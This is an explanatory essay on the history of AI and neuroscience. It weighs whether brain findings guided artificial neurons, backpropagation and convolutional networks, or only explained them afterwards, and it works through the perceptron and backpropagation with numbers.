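# Has neuroscience guided AI, or followed it?

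## What it means for brain research to guide AI

Neuroscience is the study of the nervous system, including the brain. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things people need intelligence for, such as recognising a face, playing chess or holding a conversation. The two fields have overlapped since 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical devices. Most AI today uses artificial neural networks, which descend from that description and keep some of its vocabulary. Researchers disagree about how much AI's later progress owes to discoveries about brains, and how much AI has influenced neuroscience.

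Several well-known papers give neuroscience a large share of the credit for progress in AI. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), researchers at the AI company DeepMind, held that deep learning (training networks with many layers) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) both "took root in ideas from neuroscience". In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) called neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) made the strongest claim in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, their report on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. The report opens, "The major leaps in artificial intelligence (AI) share a common origin: neuroscience." It adds that each leap was "a specific computational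 insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding".

Samuel Gershman, who studies psychology and brain science at Harvard, reads the history differently. In a 2024 paper in the journal *Biological Cybernetics*, he argued that "the strongest constraints on algorithms will always come from" the structure of the problems, since engineers are paid to solve problems, not to explain brains. Algorithms that engineers tune for practical ends then often turn out to be good models of the brain. *The promise of NeuroAI*, an essay supporting Gershman, quotes that passage and his advice to stop looking for inspiration and "look for convergence". On this view, AI mostly supplied the ideas, and the brain served as a later check on them.

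The answer matters for research funding. At a 2024 conference panel, which the podcast series Brain Inspired released as *BI 187* (2024), the theoretical neuroscientist Alexandre Pouget asked whether a public funder should put $100 million into neuroscience, in the hope of a new wave of AI, or into AI researchers who would help neuroscience. He leaned towards the AI researchers. He said neuroscience's contributions to AI were real but 40 or 50 years old, and that for decades influence had run on a "one way highway" from AI to neuroscience. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and the first author of both Zador papers, replied that companies plan three to five years ahead and basic ideas take longer. When current methods stall, he expects people who have studied how brains solve the same problem to get past the obstacle. He bases this forecast on the historical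 record.

The two men disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pouget and 26 co-authors wrote the 2022 paper, which concedes that the brain findings AI draws on are often decades old. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report with the same title on the same 2025 workshop, describes the two fields as "only" loosely connected in recent years. Kim Stachenfeld, a researcher at DeepMind, told the panel that the interaction with neuroscience there was "shrinking a lot". Seven years earlier, Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind had argued that ideas from neuroscience would become indispensable.

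### Brains, networks and recordings

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other cells and, when they add up to enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Spikes are all-or-nothing and fairly rare. According to Zador and colleagues, even very active neurons seldom fire more than 100 times a second, and typical rates in the cortex may be below one per second. A spike travels to the cell's synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Some synapses are so unreliable that only one signal in ten gets across. Synapses also differ in strength, and changes in that strength are the leading explanation of how animals learn.

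The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Neuroscientists divide it into areas, which are patches of neurons with similar connections and roughly the same function. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Other structures also matter to this history, especially the hippocampus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe and supports memory and navigation.

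An artificial neural network is a program, or more exactly a long calculation. Its units are crude stand-ins for neurons. A unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights are analogous to synaptic strengths. Units sit in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. "Deep" learning means using many layers. Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, a formula measures how far its output is from the target, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This repeats millions of times or more.

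*The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, lists what deep learning keeps from biology: neurons as units, a nonlinear response, depth, and learning by changing synaptic weights. It also describes the standard way of sending errors back through the layers as biologically implausible. So deep learning resembles the brain more in its components than in its learning procedure.

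Two ways of recording brain activity matter most here. Electrodes are fine probes that detect voltage changes close to a neuron and can time single spikes to the millisecond. For decades experimenters recorded one cell or a handful at a time, but the newer Neuropixels probes can record thousands of neurons across several brain areas at once. Most of this work uses animals, because the probe has to go into the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works from outside the skull, so it suits human volunteers. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag the neurons' activity by seconds, and each voxel, its smallest unit of measurement, combines signals from a very large number of neurons. Engineers can learn from an fMRI study which regions take part in a task, but much less about what any one cell computes.

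### Three relations and four questions

Brain research guided an AI method if the brain finding came first, the method's builders knew about it, and it shaped the part of the method that makes it work. In after-the-fact explanation, engineers build a method for engineering reasons, and scientists later use it to model or explain brain data. Convergence is the stronger claim that the brain itself uses a similar solution, which evolution and engineers reached independently.

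The Kalman filter, which *The promise of NeuroAI* discusses at length, shows why after-the-fact explanation and convergence need separate names. Rudolf Kálmán, an electrical engineer, published the filter in 1960 to estimate the changing state of a system, such as a spacecraft's position and speed, from noisy measurements. It keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement, so it never has to reprocess a whole batch. NASA engineers planning flights around the Moon adopted it because the older Wiener filter needed uniform batches of data, which meant constant input from the crew. In 1995 cognitive scientists at MIT found that a Kalman filter best explained how people moved their limbs towards a target in the dark. In 2007 Sophie Deneve, Jean-René Duhamel and Pouget proposed a neural circuit that could compute one. This is after-the-fact explanation. It would be convergence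 if there were conclusive evidence that the brain runs a Kalman filter, but so far nobody has any.

In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) urges neuroscientists to test which principles of generative AI also operate in brains, and gives five examples from machine learning, including attention and scaling laws.

Hassabis and colleagues also value convergence, which they call validation. They argue that neuroscience can both inspire new algorithms and validate ones that engineers already have. If an algorithm performs below expectations but turns out to be central to how the brain works, they reason, further engineering work on it is probably worthwhile. Gershman accepts a milder form of this view, calling convergence a "weaker" but more plausible guide than inspiration. Both sides agree that the brain can serve as a check on algorithms, but they disagree about how often a brain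 finding has given engineers an idea they did not already have.

That has to be settled case by case, and four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Did the brain finding come first?
2. Did the builders know it, and did they say they used it?
3. Does the borrowed part do the work when researchers remove or vary it?
4. Did the method later explain brain data?

Dates usually show whether the neuroscience came first, but not whether it influenced the AI. In 1998, neuroscientists published a model of how conspicuous parts of a scene draw the eye, sixteen years before computer scientists introduced an attention mechanism into machine translation. According to *The promise of NeuroAI*, the translation researchers took nothing from that model. Hassabis and colleagues do see an influence from neuroscience in the translation work, and say AI often imports such insights "in an unspoken way". If they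 are right, counting only the influences that AI researchers acknowledged will miss some real borrowing. Treating resemblance as proof of influence seems worse, though, since anyone who already knows the neuroscience can find a resemblance to it in almost any successful system.

Answering the third question requires ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. Builders can sincerely borrow something from the brain and still succeed because of more data or faster chips. A yes to the fourth question does not count against guidance. Reinforcement learning, for example, drew on research into animals and later helped explain recordings from dopamine neurons. But if only the fourth answer is yes, the brain research is an after-the-fact explanation, however well it fits.

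### No innocent eye

Deciding whether a brain finding came first is harder than it looks, because what researchers report seeing depends on the concepts they bring with them. In *Just looking*, Gershman (2021) argues that nobody can follow the advice neuroscientists often give their students, which is to look at the data and leave theory aside. Gershman takes the phrase "innocent eye" from the Victorian critic John Ruskin, who similarly told painters to see as infants do, as flat patches of colour without meaning.

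Gershman's main example is a famous accident. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had recorded for hours from a cell in visual cortex that had not responded to anything they showed. Then it fired vigorously as they slid a glass slide into place, and they eventually worked out that the faint shadow of the slide's edge had set it off. Gershman asks whether they could have recognised an edge detector without already knowing about edges, even though the discovery seems to have had no theory behind it.

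He adds that the cells may not be edge detectors. Hubel and Wiesel noticed that many of them fire less when an edge extends beyond the patch of the visual field to which the cell responds, which is odd for an edge detector. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a simple network to predict its own visual input. Units tuned to edges appeared without being built in, and they also responded less to long edges. On their account, the cell signals the difference between its input and what higher levels predicted. A long edge is easy to predict, so there is little to signal. This better description came from thinking about the problem the brain had to solve.

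Gershman makes similar points about place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations, and about dopamine neurons, whose signals made sense to theorists who already had the idea of a reward prediction error (reward received or newly expected, minus the reward expected before). He also says that experimenters tend to analyse the cells they can make sense of and set the rest aside, often because they have no description for what those cells do.

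Even with better software, researchers need existing concepts to interpret brain data. In 2015 Sam Norman-Haignere, Nancy Kanwisher and Josh McDermott used an algorithm with no built-in hypothesis to split fMRI responses from human auditory cortex into components. Four components tracked acoustic features such as pitch, one tracked speech and one tracked music. The researchers could recognise this as a striking result only because they already had the concepts of pitch, speech and music. If the algorithm had returned components they couldn't interpret, they would have had no way to tell whether these reflected a new principle or were meaningless.

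Gershman takes up two objections. The first is that an edge is hardly a theory, so people may start with some neutral powers of observation. He does not try to say where neutral observation ends. He replies that the goal is to find principles, not to catalogue which cell responds to what, and he doubts that raw perception could reveal a principle in the recordings. The second objection is that brains are powerful learners and can discover structure they were not looking for. He agrees, and says people probably arrive at theories this way in the first place, but adds that such learning relies on assumptions from earlier theories.

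If Gershman is right, engineers cannot get a finished algorithm from recordings alone, and the 2026 workshop report's picture of insights "extracted" from findings is too simple. But the argument requires only that some concept come before the finding, and that concept need not come from AI. People had the idea of an edge from ordinary sight, and Rao and Ballard were modelling the brain. The view that AI leads needs a further claim, which the physiologist Jerome Lettvin made in 1988 in a foreword to McCulloch's essays. He wrote that in neuroscience "we must know what to look for in order to recognize it", and that working artificial systems suggest what to look for. Whether they did so in a given case has to be checked against dates and documents.

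### How loose can inspiration be?

Defenders of neuroscience's influence on AI seldom claim that engineers copied the brain exactly. Hassabis and colleagues say that past contributions "rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions", and that neuroscience more often raised a question or gave a first lead towards a mechanism. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished a system's goal, the procedure that reaches it, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Hassabis and colleagues want to borrow the goals and procedures and are content to leave out the machinery. By that standard, successful borrowing should produce only a loose resemblance to the brain, and it is unfair to expect an exact copy.

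This is a reasonable reply, but if any degree of resemblance counts as inspiration, the word no longer distinguishes cases where the brain made a difference from cases where it did not. Stachenfeld came close to saying so on the 2024 panel. She draws on neuroscience in her AI work because she trained in it, and she called this a weak statement, since everyone takes ideas from their own background.

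Accounts of attention, the operation at the core of transformers (the networks behind today's chatbots), show how much the standard for crediting brain research can vary. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that brain research "loosely inspired" attention. In a 2024 interview with Paul Middlebrooks, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador called transformers "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI" and attributed their success to a good match with current computer chips. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) says that attention operations "emulate" covert attention, the brain's ability to attend to something without looking at it. By 2026 a workshop report that Zador co-wrote listed attention among specific insights from specific findings. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a transformer could use one brain-like principle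 and otherwise not resemble a brain. But the principle named in the workshop report is that processing should go selectively to relevant inputs, and an engineer with a limited budget could think of that without neuroscience.

The report's wording is about specific insights and specific findings, so its historical claims can fairly be held to that strict standard. The milder claim, that neuroscience prompted useful questions, is probably true but much harder to test.

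### Neuroscience or psychology

The answer also depends on what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues use the word in "the widest possible sense", which includes psychology and the study of behaviour. On the 2024 panel, Zador credited reinforcement learning to neuroscience "broadly construed". But in *AI and Neuroscience*, a blog post from the same year as their paper, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) trace the original idea of reinforcement learning to "theories of animal learning in psychology". Experimenters can build such theories by watching animals, without recording from their brains. Chance, Aimone and colleagues (2020) observe in *Crossing the Cleft* that recent AI advances often look closer to psychology or cognitive neuroscience, while much of neuroscience has turned towards detailed mechanisms that can seem remote from function.

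Reinforcement learning is plainly a success for neuroscience under the wide definition, but under a narrow one, which requires a finding about the nervous system, part of the credit belongs to people who studied behaviour. The distinction matters in practice, because a funder who took reinforcement learning as a reason to pay for more electrodes would have misread where the idea came from. Zador's definition of the field in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, adapting insights from neuroscience to build better AI, appears to be the narrower one, though his examples include reinforcement learning.

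Some of the ideas behind AI came from computer science as well as from the study of brains and behaviour. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* credits psychologists and computer scientists jointly with backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight contributed to a network's error. It also says that McCulloch and Pitts, whom the workshop report's history names first, drew on Alan Turing's theory of computation when they wrote about the brain.

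## Artificial neurons and backpropagation

The artificial neuron came to AI from brain research, but backpropagation, the procedure that trains networks of these neurons, came mainly from mathematics and engineering. Neuroscientists at first rejected backpropagation as a model of learning, but some now look for a version of it in the brain.

### From nerve cell to perceptron

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) wanted to work out what a network of nerve cells could compute. They started from the physiology of the all-or-none spike and two findings about timing. A neuron fires only when enough impulses reach it within a short window, which they put at under a quarter of a millisecond, and a signal takes more than half a millisecond to cross a synapse. In their simplified model, a fixed number of excited synapses makes a neuron fire,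 one active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing, and the wiring never changes.

The rest came from logic. A neuron either fires or does not, so its firing at a given moment can stand for a statement that is true or false. A neuron that fires only when both inputs are active computes "A and B". If either input is enough, it computes "A or B", and if B is inhibitory, it computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that every network without loops can be described by a logical expression of this kind. They also proved that for any such expression that is false when all the inputs are silent, there is a network that computes it.

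One of McCulloch and Pitts's examples is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. They wrote this as two rules. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They then drew a small network that obeys both rules.

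Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes McCulloch and Pitts as having "accidentally laid the foundation for artificial intelligence" while trying to explain the nervous system. Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* (2002) gives logic an earlier role. In 1923 McCulloch turned to the logic of propositions and began looking for a "psychon", the simplest possible mental event, which would either happen or not and would imply whatever had caused it. He realised only around 1929 that the all-or-none impulses of neurons matched this description. So he fitted a real finding about nerves to a concept he already had, roughly as Gershman's argument about observation would predict.

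McCulloch and Pitts knew their model was not a full account of the brain. They thought learning was a lasting change in the cells, but they modeled it with a fixed network that behaved the same way. They wrote that neither of them considered this equivalence "a factual explanation".

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule for the lasting change. Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, saw great potential in the mathematical work of McCulloch, Pitts and others, but wrote that it had so far simplified the psychological problem "almost out of existence". His own proposal was that when cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, some growth or chemical change in one or both cells makes A better at firing B. Hebb gave no formula. Modellers usually write it as

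change in w = η · x · y

where x is the activity of the sending cell, y that of the receiving cell, and η a small constant.

Hebb drew on the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had concluded that a cell needs input from at least two fibres at once to fire and that cortical cells form closed loops. But Hebb was trying to answer a psychological question, how a brief experience can leave a permanent memory. He suggested that activity circulates in a loop of cells for perhaps half a second or a second, which gives the synapses time to start changing. He called the general idea an old one and admitted that he had no direct evidence for the synaptic growth he proposed. Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo did not report lasting strengthening of synapses, in the rabbit hippocampus, until 1973. By then network builders had been using Hebb's idea for 15 years, so they had borrowed it while it was still a hypothesis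 about the brain.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, named Hebb as a source of inspiration in *The Perceptron* (1958). He complained that models in the McCulloch–Pitts tradition needed exact wiring diagrams. He assumed that the wiring of real brains is largely random at birth and differs between individuals, so he used probability theory rather than symbolic logic. His perceptron had a "retina" of sensors with random connections to a set of association units. Each association unit fired when its excitatory inputs minus its inhibitory ones reached a threshold, and then helped to drive one or more response units. In the simplest versions, active units gained strength, much as Hebb had proposed. Others used reward and punishment, and Rosenblatt simulated some of these on an IBM 704.

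The rule that textbooks now call the perceptron rule is the error-correction procedure, which Rosenblatt (1962) defined in a later book. In modern notation the unit outputs +1 if its weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b is above 0, and −1 otherwise. If the output matches the target t, which is +1 or −1, nothing changes. If it does not,

new wᵢ = wᵢ + t·xᵢ  and  new b = b + t

Suppose the weights are 0.5 and −1, b is 0, both inputs are 1 and the target is +1. The sum is 0.5 − 1 + 0 = −0.5, so the unit outputs −1, which is wrong. The rule adds 1 to each weight and to b, giving 1.5, 0 and 1. The sum for the same input is now 2.5 and the output is +1.

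Correcting the weights for one example can make them wrong on another, so the corrections might continue forever. Rosenblatt's group proved that they stop if any set of weights classifies every example correctly, and Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof. Each correction moves the weights at least a fixed distance in the direction of a correct solution, so after n corrections their squared length has grown at least in proportion to n². But because corrections happen only on examples that the current weights get wrong, each one increases the squared length by at most a fixed amount, so it grows at most in proportion to n. These bounds contradict each other for large n, so the corrections must stop. The proof does not depend on any facts about neurons. After finishing, Novikoff learned that Shmuel Agmon had studied similar correction procedures for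 systems of inequalities in 1954.

The error signal did not come from physiology either. In Rosenblatt's design, a control system outside the perceptron judged whether its responses were right or wrong, and he noted that in experiments with hardware this control system was generally a human operator.

The perceptron's main weakness was that only its last set of connections learned. Rosenblatt showed that a perceptron can represent any classification if it has one association unit for every possible input, but he called this uneconomical. With a retina of 20 by 20 on-off sensors, it would take 2⁴⁰⁰ units. A practical network needs association units that learn useful features. Training them requires determining how much each one contributed to an error that is measured only at the output.

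### Where backpropagation came from

The solution is to apply the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards, so that no intermediate result needs computing twice. Control engineers found this method early, when they wanted to choose a sequence of settings, such as the steering of a rocket over a flight, that would bring a system close to a target at the end. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson published gradient formulas for such problems in 1960 and 1962. An early setting affects the result only through everything that follows it, as a weight in an early layer affects a network's output only through the later layers. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that training a network is a standard problem in optimal control if all the training examples go into one large network.

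Computer science also has a claim to the origin of backpropagation. *Historical Context and Timeline*, a chapter from a university course, lists Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis on reverse-mode automatic differentiation, a general method for computing the derivatives of a long calculation by working backward from its result. Kuzovkin (2020), in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, also credits Paul Werbos's 1974 work.

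Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation famous among network researchers with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They cited four works, none on control theory, and said that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants. In *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, Widrow and Lehr likewise describe the perceptron rule, backpropagation and several other training rules as independent inventions whose connections became clear only in hindsight.

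A network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y is enough to show the method. Ignoring the constants b, and using the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

h = σ(w₁x),  y = σ(w₂h),  E = ½(y − d)²

where d is the desired output and E the error. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the chain rule gives

δ = (y − d) · y(1 − y)
∂E/∂w₂ = δ · h
∂E/∂w₁ = δ · w₂ · h(1 − h) · x

Let x = 2, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2 and d = 1. The forward pass gives h = 0.5 and y = 0.731. The backward pass gives δ = −0.269 × 0.197 = −0.053. The slope for w₂ is −0.053 × 0.5 = −0.026, and the slope for w₁ is −0.053 × 2 × 0.25 × 2 = −0.053. Moving each weight against its slope with a step size of 1 changes w₁ to 0.053 and w₂ to 2.026. The output rises to 0.744, slightly closer to 1. With more layers, the backward step repeats, using each layer's δ values to compute those of the layer below.

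Rumelhart and colleagues tested whether hidden units would learn features that nobody had built in. One network had to decide whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, which no network without hidden units can do. It learned to do this with just two hidden units after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Another network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, from statements such as "Colin has aunt Margaret". It trained on 100 of the 104 statements and got the remaining four right. Its hidden units came to encode generation, nationality and branch of the family, though the input represented each person only by a separate unit.

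The calculus behind backpropagation works only if a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output. The output of an all-or-none unit is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore used units with a smooth response, dropping the all-or-none behavior of real neurons that had let McCulloch and Pitts treat them as logic. Kuzovkin credits neuroscience with the original unit but says that the unit now only superficially resembles a biological neuron.

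By the tests used so far, brain research guided the design of the artificial neuron but not backpropagation. Rumelhart and colleagues described their goal as a powerful "synaptic modification rule", so interest in brains helped to set the problem, but no earlier finding about brains shaped the solution. If backpropagation is one of AI's major leaps, it is a counterexample to the 2026 workshop report's claim that each leap came from a specific neuroscience finding. Rumelhart and colleagues also wrote in their 1986 paper that the procedure, in its current form, is "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

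### Why neuroscientists objected

Francis Crick, who had moved from the structure of DNA to neuroscience, made the best-known case against it in a 1989 *Nature* article, *The recent excitement about neural networks*. He thought the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation because, taken literally, the method requires information to travel quickly backwards along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. Critics since then have concentrated on three difficulties, all of which are present in the small network above.

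The correction to w₁ used the value of w₂. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of the hidden cell's axon, and the cell has no obvious way to detect it. A separate pathway could carry the error back, and the cortex does have many connections running from higher areas to lower ones. But each backward synapse would have to keep matching the strength of the corresponding forward synapse as learning changed both. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

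The correction also uses h, which the network computed on the forward pass, so the network has to store h and take in no new input while the error travels back. Brains receive input continuously. Feedback in the cortex also changes the activity of the cells it reaches, whereas the backward signal in an artificial network changes only the weights.

Finally, backpropagation gives every hidden unit its own error signal, with an exact size and a sign. The best-established teaching signals in the brain, such as those tied to reward, look more like a broadcast that sends much the same signal to many cells. A network can learn from a broadcast if each cell compares its own random fluctuations with how good the outcome was. But millions of other cells are fluctuating too, so any one cell's effect is hard to detect and learning becomes very slow.

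### Looking for backpropagation in the brain

Backpropagation worked so well that theorists began to ask whether a brain could get similar results by other means. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) found that the backward connections need not match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces w₂ in the formula for w₁ with a fixed random number B. On a standard test with handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer misclassified about 2% of test images, whether trained with feedback alignment or ordinary backpropagation.

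This works because the forward weights adapt to the backward ones, even though B starts with the wrong sign half the time. Suppose B is positive. The rule then raises the hidden unit's activity when the output is too low and lowers it when the output is too high, so the unit becomes more active on examples that call for a high output. The ordinary rule for w₂ then makes w₂ positive too, after which the random signal points in roughly the right direction.

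Predictive-coding accounts build on a circuit that Rao and Ballard proposed in 1999, in which cells signal the difference between their input and a prediction. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) gave every unit in a network a partner that computes such a difference. During learning, the network's output is held at the correct answer while all other activity settles. The partner units' values are then close to backpropagation's δ terms, and each synapse can change using only the activity of the two cells it joins, as in Hebb's rule. The match is close only under certain conditions, such as when the errors are small, and settling takes many steps for every example. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argued that the mismatch with backpropagation may be an advantage. They proposed that the brain first settles on the activity it should have had and then changes synapses to fit, so that new learning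 disturbs old learning less.

Neither model is evidence about real brains, but experimenters have recently begun to test the idea behind them, that individual neurons get their own error signals. Several theorists had suggested that a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, might receive ordinary input near the cell body and teaching signals in its distant upper branches, the apical dendrites. Both could then arrive at once, with no separate backward pass.

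Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites*, tested this in mice with a brain-computer interface. They picked two intermingled groups of four or five neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. Raising the activity of one group relative to the other rotated a striped pattern on a screen, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. Because the experimenters chose which cells helped and which hurt, they knew what sign of error each cell ought to receive. They imaged calcium, a marker of activity, in the cell bodies and apical dendrites of the same cells. The difference between dendrite and cell body carried information about reward and error, and its sign depended on which group the cell belonged to. It also predicted how the cell's activity would change with learning. When the researchers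 disrupted the dendritic signals with light, the mice learned poorly.

This is the best evidence so far against the view that the cortex learns only from broadcast signals. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation, since other algorithms also send each unit its own signal. The recorded cells also controlled the screen directly, which makes them more like output units than hidden ones. Backpropagation was invented for the harder problem of working out how much units several steps upstream contributed to an error, and nobody has yet shown that a brain does this.

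The brain may use more than one learning rule. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Synapses on the lower branches strengthened when they were active together with the cell's own spikes, as Hebb had proposed. Synapses on the apical branches strengthened when they were active together with neighbouring synapses, even when the researchers blocked the cell from firing.

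### How the alternatives perform

If the brain uses a simpler rule that works as well as backpropagation, engineers would like to have it, partly because backpropagation has to store every layer's activity. So far, the rules the brain could plausibly use do well on small problems but fall behind on large ones. Bartunov, Santoro, Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues (2018) tried several on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Feedback alignment got about 93% of test images wrong, compared with about 71% for backpropagation in the same network. The other rules they tried did worse than feedback alignment.

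Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) closed most of the gap with backpropagation on ImageNet by letting the backward connections learn to match the forward ones without copying them. This is good evidence that the weight transport problem can be solved, and it suggests that random feedback fell short because its updates were too far from the true gradient. Their method still needs an exact error for each unit.

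The results are less encouraging for language models. Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of increasing size with a variant of feedback alignment that sends the output error directly to every layer. They found no size at which the reduction in computation made up for the loss in quality. Predictive coding has worked poorly in deep networks because the error signals fade before they reach the early layers. Innocenti and colleagues (2025) used it to train networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple image classification. Companies still train their large language models with backpropagation.

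## Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small filters at every position in an image. These networks dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s. People who credit neuroscience with progress in AI often cite them because their overall design goes back to recordings from single neurons in cats. But reusing each filter across the whole image, one of their most useful features, was an engineering shortcut that fits those recordings poorly.

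### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel had found by accident, with a glass slide, that a cell in the visual cortex could respond to an edge. To find out what else such cells respond to, they shone spots and slits of light into the eyes of 24 anaesthetised cats. *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) describes 45 cells, each studied for two to nine hours. For most of them, they could map a receptive field, the region in which light changed the cell's firing. In many fields, light on a long narrow strip made the cell fire more and light on either side made it fire less, or the reverse.

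One cell fired strongly when a slit of light 1° wide and 8° long was vertical over its receptive field, and did not respond when the slit was horizontal. The vertical slit fell only on the strip that excited the cell. The horizontal slit covered a little of that strip and more of the opposing regions, so the effects cancelled.

Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classified 233 cells as simple and 70 as complex. A cell was simple if a map of its responses to small spots of light was enough to predict roughly how it would respond to any shape. Small spots often had no effect on complex cells, or produced mixed responses that explained little. A complex cell might need a slit at a particular angle, but it would respond to that slit almost anywhere in its receptive field.

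Hubel and Wiesel suggested a wiring scheme to explain this. In their scheme, several simple cells that prefer the same angle, but have fields at slightly different positions, all feed one complex cell. An edge at that angle excites at least one of the simple cells anywhere in those fields, so the complex cell fires. They added that if complex cells fed a cell at a higher level, that cell could respond to a whole shape regardless of its exact position. The brain would then not need a separate detector for every place a shape might appear.

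They had recorded both types of cell, but the wiring they proposed was a guess, which they called "obviously tentative". The idea about whole shapes was speculation about how recognition might work.

### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the guess into a working program. His 1975 network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two positions as two different patterns. Fukushima (1980) fixed this in *Neocognitron* with alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells, which he modelled on simple and complex cells. Each S-cell detects a feature in a small patch. Each C-cell takes input from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions, and responds strongly if at least one of them does.

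The network had three of these S–C pairs. After training on letters, for instance, S-cells in the first pair might detect the pointed top of an A and the two places where the crossbar meets the sides. An S-cell in the next pair would respond only if these features appeared in roughly the right arrangement. The arrangement didn't have to be exact because the C-cells in between tolerated small shifts. This tolerance grew with each pair, and each of the 24 cells in the last layer received input from the whole image.

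Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each at random positions, without labeling them. Each digit came to excite just one cell in the last layer, wherever the digit appeared and even if he distorted it slightly. With all ten digits, the network worked only if he adjusted the settings and the presentation of the patterns carefully. He thought it needed more cells, but his computer did not have enough memory to test this.

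Fukushima cited Hubel and Wiesel as the source of the structure, though he knew that their hierarchy was not quite right. Some complex cells receive input directly from the lateral geniculate body, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, without any simple cells in between. He kept the hierarchy as a description of the main flow of information. He also extended it upwards, citing cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, that responded to shapes as complicated as the silhouette of a monkey's hand. Like the network builders who used Hebb's rule, he was borrowing a hypothesis about the brain that had not been established.

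Fukushima's main addition was to arrange the S-cells in sheets and require all the cells in a sheet to keep the same input weights during learning, with each cell applying them at its own position. When one cell strengthened its synapses, the program made the same change to all the others in its sheet. The first layer had 6,144 S-cells with 25 excitatory inputs each, or about 154,000 synapses, but only 600 different strengths. Fukushima called this a hypothesis, and wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses develop in this way or what mechanism could make them do so. He offered only indirect support, noting that nerve fibres from the eyes of fish and amphibians grow back in an orderly map after injury.

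### Weight sharing

The saving is easiest to see in a single layer that turns an image of 32 by 32 pixels into a map of the same size. There are 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. If every output unit connects to every pixel, the layer needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. If each output unit sees only the 3 by 3 patch around its own position, it needs 9 weights, and the layer needs 9 × 1,024 = 9,216. If all the output units use the same 3 by 3 filter, the layer needs 9. (These counts leave out the added constants and assume a border of zeros around the image.)

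With a shared filter, the output at row i and column j is

output(i, j) = f( Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b) + c )

where x is the image, c is a constant, and a and b each run over −1, 0 and 1. Suppose the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On a uniform patch the positive and negative terms cancel and the sum is 0. On a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3. The filter therefore detects vertical edges of this kind, and the map records where they are. If the image moves two pixels to the right, the map does too. Mathematicians call this sliding operation a convolution, which gives the networks their name.

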